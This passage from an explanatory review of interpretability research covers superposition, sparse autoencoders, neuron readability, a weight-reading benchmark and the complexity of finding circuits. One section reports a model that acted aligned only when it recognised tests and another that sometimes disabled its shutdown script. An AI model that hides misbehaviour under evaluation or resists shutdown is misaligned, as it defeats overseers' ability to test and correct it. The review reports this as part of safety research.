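A computer can do that for arithmetic, because each operation has at most 90,601 problems when both numbers are between 0 and 300. Nobody can list every case in medicine. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman with a sudden, severe headache and asked what other symptom to check for. Its answer was neck stiffness, which was sensible because units for bleeding around the brain supported it. Units for the symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not especially likely. The researchers say the model seems to combine many rules of thumb in such cases, some medically sounder than others. A doctor could judge each rule and still be unable to predict the model's advice for the next patient.

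### Whether other parts would give a shorter list

A long list may also result from dividing the network in the wrong places. Someone who studied the 512 neurons of the modular addition network one by one, instead of grouping them by frequency, would seem to find hundreds of odd rules.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for better divisions by splitting the weights themselves into components. Each component should have a short description, and these descriptions should combine to explain the whole network. Every combination of components is also a possible set of weights for the original architecture, so the researchers don't have to guess the form of the computation beforehand. If arithmetic in language models has a shorter description than 3,200 rules, a method like this might find it.

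A list of unrelated facts can't be shortened by dividing the network into different parts, but it may be possible to separate the facts from the rest. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* does this by changing the weights slightly in different directions and measuring the effect on the loss over a large dataset. The loss changes a lot along directions that many examples rely on, and hardly at all along directions that hold memorised text, because these affect few examples. Goodfire then suppresses the directions that hold memorised text to reduce what the model can recite. If the separation were clean, readers could concentrate on the shared computation and leave the facts to a program that looks them up. Arithmetic is difficult to separate this way because an entry such as "6 and 9 give a number ending in 5" is both a memorised fact and a step that the model uses in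 many calculations.

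## Whether single weights, neurons or learned features are the right parts to read

The length of a network's description depends partly on how the reader divides the network. A single weight means little apart from the neurons it connects, so neurons are the next choice. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that networks spread each feature over many neurons. Researchers who accepted this explanation mostly stopped reading neurons directly and built tools to find better parts. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped persuade the field of the hypothesis argued that neurons were the right parts after all.

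### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is in French, contains computer code or is a weather report. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weather | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the products. For a French text, it stores (1, 0). The check for French gives 1, and the checks for code and weather both give −0.5. A rectifier sets the negative results to 0, so all three results are correct.

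The scheme works less well for a French weather report, because the two rows add up to (0.5, −0.87) and the checks for French and weather each give only 0.5. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of these features have more than one. The network can then fit three features into the space of two, with an occasional error.

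The two numbers are confusing when read separately. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for both code and weather. If the two numbers were neurons, each would seem to respond to unrelated things, although the network can tell the features apart.

The connections become confusing too. Suppose the network should raise the score of "le" for French, "return" for code and "rain" for weather, and each word uses the same row as its feature. Multiplying a feature's row by a word's row and adding the products gives the feature's effect on that word:

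| | "le" | "return" | "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weather | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The 1s are the intended connections. The six values of −0.5 exist only because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. The network makes "return" less likely in French text as a by-product of this overlap, but a reader might well believe that it had learned to do so, and might even think of a reason for it.

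Researchers call the numbers in this table virtual weights, because the network's file stores only the rows, not their products. The ones that come from overlap are called interference weights. Overlaps are smaller when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, but a model with thousands of features has millions of such pairs.

### Interference weights in a trained model

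In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a toy network to imitate a larger one whose connections they knew. They found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit. Because the intended connections of an ordinary model are unknown, the follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, counts a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

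The follow-up examines the one-layer transformer with the misleading connection from "IN" to "utions". The model has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The researchers replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned features and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They scored each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. Removing a harmful weight lowers the loss, so its helpfulness is negative.

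The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from that token, because other parts of the model overrode it. The most effective weights from "IN" were those to "T" and "E", which are both plausible ways to continue a word in capitals.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, which helped show what the feature did. Another feature was active on line breaks, but its largest incoming weights came from positions in the text. A second path, through the attention heads, almost exactly cancelled the differences between positions, so anyone who read only those incoming weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depended on position.

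Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But removing 70% of the 331 million virtual weights still leaves 99 million, 34 times as many weights as the original file contains. The researchers also estimate that there are more helpful virtual weights than parameters in the original model. For these features, then, interference explains why some connections look absurd but not why the description is so long. The researchers suspect that other parts would give a shorter description.

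### Dictionaries of learned features

The most common remedy for superposition is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features from the first network's activations. It works like this:

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, as a list of numbers x for each token.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn x into a much longer list f of feature values, none of them negative, and then to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions.
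3. Penalise both the error in the rebuilt list, x̂, and the total of the feature values, by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The constant λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions.
4. Look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.

In the example with three features, a dictionary with the right directions can describe the pair (−0.5, 0.87) as 1 of code. It could also describe the pair as 0.5 of French, 1.5 of code and 0.5 of weather, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The feature values total 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

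Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders to extract many understandable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, as its Transformer Circuits Thread describes. The method also works on image networks such as InceptionV1, where researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, but with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find detectors that fill gaps, and to split some neurons with mixed responses into simpler features.

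A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that using the rebuilt activations at just one layer usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact requires dictionaries at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. A description that leaves out this much may miss the parts of the model that are hardest to explain.

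The Google DeepMind interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with results that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as mixed. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or thing. The usual summary scores for autoencoders are also weak evidence, since they often can't distinguish features a network learned to compute from patterns already in its input.

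Even a perfect dictionary would describe activations, not weights. Its features would pass through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than the dictionary has features, so the virtual weights between features would still include interference.

### Splitting the weights into components

Since 2025, Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues have developed methods that divide the weights, instead of the activations, into components. Each component has the same shape as the original weights, and together the components must add up to those weights. The network should need only a few components for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

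The network with two numbers and three features shows what the search looks for. Its first layer has six weights:

first number = 1 × French − 0.5 × code − 0.5 × weather  
second number = 0 × French + 0.87 × code − 0.87 × weather

Dividing the weights by row gives one component for each number, and both components are then required to process code or weather. Dividing them by column gives one component for each feature. When a text contains only code, the French and weather components can then be removed without changing the network's result. The method selects the division by column, and so recovers three separate mechanisms from two numbers that the features share.

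The researchers' first version estimated how much each component contributed to an output. It took a lot of computing power and was sensitive to its settings. Their second version, also from 2025, trains small networks to predict which components an input needs. It then turns the other components down by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, so the search includes a form of the intervention test for a faithful description. The second version identified the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the first, and it could handle slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since applied the approach to language models.

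Because the components must add up to the original weights, this approach avoids the unexplained remainder that dictionaries leave. But it can't guarantee a short description. A network that had memorised 1,500 unrelated facts might need 1,500 components, and a reader would also have to work out how the components interact.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped produce some of that evidence. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

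*Overturning Everything!* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains why the generated images that researchers used to name such neurons could mislead. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images even when the neuron didn't detect animals. Cammarata changed the method so that the generated images activated the network more like real photographs do. He also examined what lowers the neuron's value.

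By this account, the neuron only detects V shapes, and people had mislabeled it. Pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats raise its value, and round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

A second famous example, which Cammarata found with Olah in 2019, seemed to show a network storing a car feature in a combination of neurons for dogs. According to Leiphone, Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether cars or dogs. Cammarata adds that no later part of the network uses the supposed combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

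Leiphone reports that he also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. Each of the ten neurons then covered a broader category. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, the ten neurons should have mixed unrelated features.

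This result is good evidence about curves, which have an obvious broader category. It is weaker evidence about facts such as which sport each athlete plays, because no broader fact could replace a thousand unrelated ones. The network's last layer, where almost no neurons had been readable, is a stronger case. Cammarata made architectural changes of the kind newer networks use, without changing the network's size or training data, and could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons. He found similarly readable networks across a 300-fold range of sizes.

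Cammarata and the researchers who use dictionaries still disagree about which features in InceptionV1 are real. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* treats the extra detectors as real features hidden in the neurons. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that features from sparse autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the autoencoders create some of these features.

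### Neurons in language models

A neuron in a modern language model can take large negative values as well as positive ones. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles, and they may have different jobs. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

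He warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him.

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise by recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each extension makes sense to someone who knows the neuron's history, but that history doesn't necessarily make the network's next step easier to follow. The finished neuron may produce the same number for "diy" as for "do it yourself", and later layers receive only that number, so a reader still has to find out which cases those layers treat alike.

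The companion paper gives more detail about one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied neurons that calculate

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the input, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of the rectifier. The neuron then adds a times a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the residual stream. Because a is a product, it can be large and negative.

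Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert layers to zero for each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

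AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because a description as simple as "Colorado" rules out nearly all random passages. In a harder test, a model predicted a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Using the predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a substitution could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

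Other research supports the claim that neurons are usable parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits from input to output.

### What a neuron writes

Part of the disagreement comes from describing a neuron only by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at output vectors instead. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for questions about a password-cracking tool and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John", the name shared by John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

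Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. As in the study of athletes and sports, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they argue that a fact spread across many neurons can still be readable. This is more hopeful than the earlier study's result, though finding related concepts is easier than explaining how the weights retrieve the right answer.

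Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to use neurons for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons from their descriptions and outputs, with no further training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

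### Critics and the number of neurons per token

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, gives several responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

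Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main function, while Hilton estimates that people understand 0.01% of how a model works. These are estimates of different things, so both could be roughly right.

The sparsity results in the companion paper come from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the test kept the strongest neurons for each token and found how many the model needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed went up:

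| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token would take 79 hours at one label a second. Many probably contribute little to any particular question, so a reader might need far fewer. But even if the percentage of neurons that matter falls, the number to read may not.

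The figure of 92.2% also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token in the model Goodfire tested. When inneratom-ai included this block, their rule kept about 18% of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%, still above the original 7.8%.

Expert layers can also look more readable than they are, because the router sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

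### From labels to an account of how neurons combine

A complete list of labels would still not explain how the neurons produce an answer together. For example, the one-layer transformer with the "utions" weight correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", using contributions from the current token, the attention heads and the neurons. The current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the neurons to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because all three sources give it a fairly high score.

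Labelling these contributions by their strongest effects would therefore give three wrong answers and no hint of the right one. The same problem arose with Llama3-8B's many small rules for arithmetic. There are about 41 billion possible pairs of 286,000 neurons, and although most presumably don't matter, researchers still have to find the ones that do. Good labels make this search easier because a researcher can make a sensible guess about what two neurons do together, then test it by changing those neurons.

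A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text may also fail to cover an unusual prompt that combines many weak activations. The test with 92.2% of activations removed has the same weakness, since an average loss can hide a large change in a few cases. These rare cases matter because researchers originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, including in models not yet built, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out.

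### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that even a nearly complete account still felt far out of reach, and that the useful results so far had come from partial understanding. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

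One of its examples is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the weights computed the direction. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The Google DeepMind team read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the instructions. The model then always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internals.

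The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, and its members disagree about how much effort basic research deserves. One reader objected that scientists can hardly ever predict how a major discovery will be useful, so choosing projects by expected benefit could exclude the most important ones. The team accepts this might be true, but thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers to basic science than its value justifies.

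Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Another is that models have started doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their text less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers also need to find out why models have behaved badly in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems.

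Anthropic has made more progress on translating a model's activations into ordinary language, and some of its monitoring systems already use such translations. These translations can help explain what a model was doing on a particular occasion without anyone reading its weights. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

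## What the weights alone do not settle

The weights determine a network's output for every possible input, but they don't show which inputs it will receive or what its input and output numbers represent. Even a reader with unlimited time and a correct label for every part could not answer these questions from the weights alone. Other questions can be answered from the weights, but finding the answers could take longer than any reader or computer has.

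### Which inputs occur

Gao and colleagues could tell from the circuit of their sparse Python model that it would fail on long nested lists. How often it fails in use can't be determined from the weights alone, because that depends on how often people write such lists, which varies from one programmer to another.

Whether a step is reasonable can also depend on the inputs. A reader might find from the weights that a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, but could object to this step only if they knew that some photographs show huskies on grass.

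Circuits depend on inputs too, because researchers look for the parts of the network that matter on a chosen set of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a group that got very different circuits for the same behaviour after paraphrasing the prompts.

### A benchmark that separates weights from data

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani used the WEBench benchmark to measure how much unseen inputs matter. They tested GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra received a task description and any weight files, and could write programs to analyse the weights. It could run a network at most 50 times and could not train anything. The trained networks had no more than about 400,000 weights, so their size could not explain a failure.

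The researchers sorted the tasks by what fixes the correct answer:

| What fixes the correct answer | Attempts passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a statistical model given in the task | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 69% |

Tasks that depend only on the weights can still be hard. In one, a network of 23 neurons contained several counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to repeat. It could run the network for only 1,024 steps at a time. In one version, two counters with periods of 152 and 428 steps coincided every 16,264 steps, the smallest number divisible by both. That event drove four more counters, which multiplied the period by 488, 234, 66 and 220, so the last output repeated after 26,966,815,349,760 steps. Astra read the periods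 from the weights and solved all 20 versions of the task without running any of the networks.

The networks of counters had constructed weights, which a program had written from a design. Astra passed all 478 attempts on networks with constructed weights, and 241 of its 243 failures were on networks that had learned their weights from data.

In one of the failed tasks, Astra had to rewrite the final layer of a classifier for 20 cat and dog breeds so that it predicted ten classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. In all ten attempts, Astra gave each new class roughly the average of its two breeds' weights, and every attempt failed. To see why, suppose a photograph of breed A produces the numbers (2, 0) just before the final layer, and the weights are (3, 0) for breed A and (0, 3) for breed B. Breed A scores 6 and breed B scores 0. The averaged weights, (1.5, 1.5), score only 3, so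 another class that scored 4 would beat the correct one. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (3, 3), which scores 6. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks.

A reader can prove from the weights that the average falls short of the higher score by half the difference between the two breeds' scores. But that difference depends on the photographs, and it is large when a photograph clearly shows one breed and not the other.

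Two further tasks also suggest that the direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. In one, Astra had to say whether each of ten changes to a classifier would make it better or worse at recognising a certain breed. It passed all 30 scored attempts, mostly by looking at the few weights that mattered most for that breed. In the other, it had to say whether each of ten repairs would bring a damaged classifier to within eight percentage points of its original accuracy. It got all ten verdicts right in only 2 of 40 attempts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks used different networks and some passes in the first may have relied on regularities in how the researchers generated the changes.

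### How much the gap proves

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made tasks harder in steps to find where Astra's pass rate fell, so the 31% failure rate on unseen data partly reflects which tasks they chose to build. It does not measure the share of questions that weights leave open. On constructed weights, the pass rate stayed at 100% at every level of difficulty.

The effects of learned weights and unseen data are also hard to separate, because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used trained networks. But when the answer did not depend on unseen data, Astra failed only 6% of attempts on trained networks.

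The scoring rule matters even more, because the researchers counted a miss as a failure only if they could show that a permitted method passed on the same network. They left out 149 misses for which they had no such method. So in most of the counted failures, a better reader could have succeeded with what Astra had. A few of the demonstrations are weaker because they used rules tuned on other networks whose answers were known.

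A newer model's results support this reading. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14 of 15 attempts that depended on unseen photographs, while GPT-6 Astra had passed only one on the same tasks. Part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the tasks where the older model had done worst and did not run it again.

Information was more clearly missing in a task about a changed sensor. A classifier had learned from one sensor's readings, and a new sensor rotated, scaled and shifted those readings by unknown amounts. The classifier's weights contained no information about these changes. Astra passed every scored attempt when it had 16 or 64 readings from the new sensor, but only 5 of 20 when it had four or eight. Four or eight readings were sometimes too few to determine which way the new sensor had rotated the old values.

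### What a file records about its inputs

A network's file can contain a good deal of information about its training data. Many image networks have normalization layers, which rescale the output of each neuron or filter using its average and variance over the training images. The file stores these statistics with the weights.

Suppose three filters compute x, y and x + y, and their stored variances are 4, 9 and 19. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of x and y is therefore (19 − 4 − 9)/2 = 3. Someone who knows x can then estimate y: if x is 1 above its average, the best linear estimate of y is 3/4 above y's average.

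Astra used this method on a classifier of 12 breeds after the researchers had deleted between three and seven of the 12 colour values in every small block of each photograph. The first layer had 96 filters, which gave 96 equations for the 78 variances and covariances of the 12 values. Astra solved them, worked out how to estimate the missing values from the remaining ones, and wrote this correction into the first layer. Astra passed 49 of 50 attempts without seeing a photograph.

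Sometimes the weights are also enough to prove something about every possible photograph. When Astra had to merge two classifiers, it found that the inputs to certain neurons could never be negative, and that these neurons had no negative weights or biases. Their rectifiers therefore never changed anything, and a much smaller set of neurons could replace them. All 70 attempts passed. The researchers had classed this task as depending on unseen data because they graded it on hidden photographs, but the proof holds whatever the photographs show. Reclassifying all six families of tasks that were hard to classify would change the result for unseen data only slightly, to 481 of 722.

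### What the inputs and outputs stand for

A network that adds modulo 12 could be adding hours on a clock or transposing notes in the twelve-note scale. The weights would be the same, so a reader could describe every step of the calculation and still not know what it was for.

An image classifier gives a reader more clues, because someone who knows that the inputs are pixels and what a truck looks like could in principle work out which output responds to trucks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 does this. Claude received all the weights of small image networks as text, about 125,000 numbers per network, without class names. It could not run the networks or use any tools.

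Some of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude recognised the dataset and found that the weights separated these two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude again found the right four outputs, but it assumed the classes were in the usual order, so it took the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

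In another session, Claude correctly named all ten outputs of a CIFAR-10 network that were in the standard order. It said, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which," and relied on the standard order to tell the members of each pair apart.

Claude did worse on a network that sorts satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. It said with 70% confidence that the network classified photographs of animals. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green raised output 4, but concluded that this output meant "frog" when it stood for trees. It also found a strong link between two outputs and called them cat and dog, but they were buildings and roads.

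Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, including the one on the reordered network. A reader without tools may be unable to follow 125,000 weights through every layer. The experiment shows that Claude filled in meanings from memory, but it does not show that a more thorough reader would have to.

Astra did have tools in a similar WEBench task, in which the researchers shuffled the outputs of a classifier of 12 breeds. It named all 12 correctly on seven of ten networks when given seven of the names, but on only one of ten when given none. With no names given, it still got 49 of 120 outputs right, while random matching would average ten. A program of about 40 lines with a table of breed traits did better than Astra when both had some of the names. The weights contained traces of what each breed looks like, but the program needed outside knowledge of cats and dogs to turn them into names.

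An earlier version of the task was much easier because Astra could reconstruct the random numbers used to generate the task files and read off the hidden answers. It passed four of five attempts at that version and none of five after the researchers rebuilt the task.

*Mixed Signals* (2026) found the same reliance on prior knowledge with networks trained on brain and heart recordings. No language model could tell from the weights what a network had learned to do. The best score was 0.33, hardly above the same model's 0.29 on untrained networks. Claude Opus usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named the task the dataset is best known for.

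### The cost of finding a circuit

The weights fully determine whether a network contains a small circuit for a given output, but finding the circuit may be infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied this question for networks made of layers of ReLU neurons:

*Given a network, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network?*

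Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it. But 100 neurons can form 2^100 sets, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

A cleverer method might avoid most of that work. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n³, which is only a million steps for n = 100. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the circuit question is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no such method works for every network.

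Their proof starts with a problem known to be hard, which is to determine from a list of people and who knows whom whether some group of k people all know one another. The researchers build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four, the circuit has 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the group problem quickly.

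Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no tractable method is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or to come as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. According to their later paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the problem remains hard even when the network is shallow.

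Removing neurons one at a time, and keeping each removal that does no harm, is a shortcut that can leave more neurons than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with an example, simplified here. Three parts receive two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. One part passes on x₂ and the other two both pass on x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts give 1. The two copies of x₁ always cancel, so the output is x₂ and the first part alone is enough. But removing only one copy of x₁ leaves the other uncancelled, which breaks the circuit, so the shortcut keeps all three parts.

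A circuit that works on one input may fail on another. Even checking that a proposed circuit matches the network on every possible input can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder still.

### Restrictions that make the search feasible

Less ambitious questions can be tractable. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, even if other neurons in it are unnecessary. They call it quasi-minimal. A program can find one by repeated halving:

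1. Put the neurons in any order. With all of them in place the network gives its usual output, and with all of them removed it doesn't.
2. Remove the first half. If the output stays the same, the change from working to failing must come later in the order. If not, it came earlier.
3. Keep halving the range until only one neuron is left in it.

The circuit still works after removing all the neurons before that one in the order, but removing that neuron as well breaks it. Finding it among a million neurons takes about 20 tests, but the circuit may still be far too large to read.

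Finding neurons that respond to a concept is also tractable if someone supplies examples. For instance, a program can run the network on pictures with and without dogs and list the neurons whose activation reaches a chosen level on every dog picture and on none of the others. It is also tractable to check whether the output for a given input stays the same whichever neurons in a small group are removed. A group of 20 neurons has about a million combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.

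Some hard problems have programs that usually solve them quickly. One is satisfiability, a standard logic problem, and the search for a small circuit that works on a single input can be translated into it. No one knows an efficient way to translate the search for a small circuit that works on every input.

### Whether trained networks are hard cases

A proof of NP-hardness shows that circuits are hard to find in the worst case, but training doesn't necessarily produce worst-case networks. The networks in the proof encode puzzles about groups of people, while a trained network may have regularities that make its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that fail on new inputs.

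That evidence is not conclusive. Search methods could also disagree because a network has several equally good circuits, or because the methods are poor. Readers also don't always need the smallest circuit. Researchers worked out the rotation method for modular addition without finding the smallest circuit, because the weights had a pattern mathematicians already knew.

Hadad and colleagues measured how stronger guarantees affect the size of circuits in small image networks and the time needed to find them. Their program joins a network to a copy that contains only the proposed circuit, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to prove that the outputs stay close for every small change to the image. Circuits found by testing sample images had this property in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier always had it and were only slightly larger,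 but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find on average, compared with less than a second when testing sample images.

Estimating the smallest possible circuit also required solving an NP-complete problem, which existing programs can often do in practice. The result supports the view that hard problems can have manageable cases, but only for small networks, because verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

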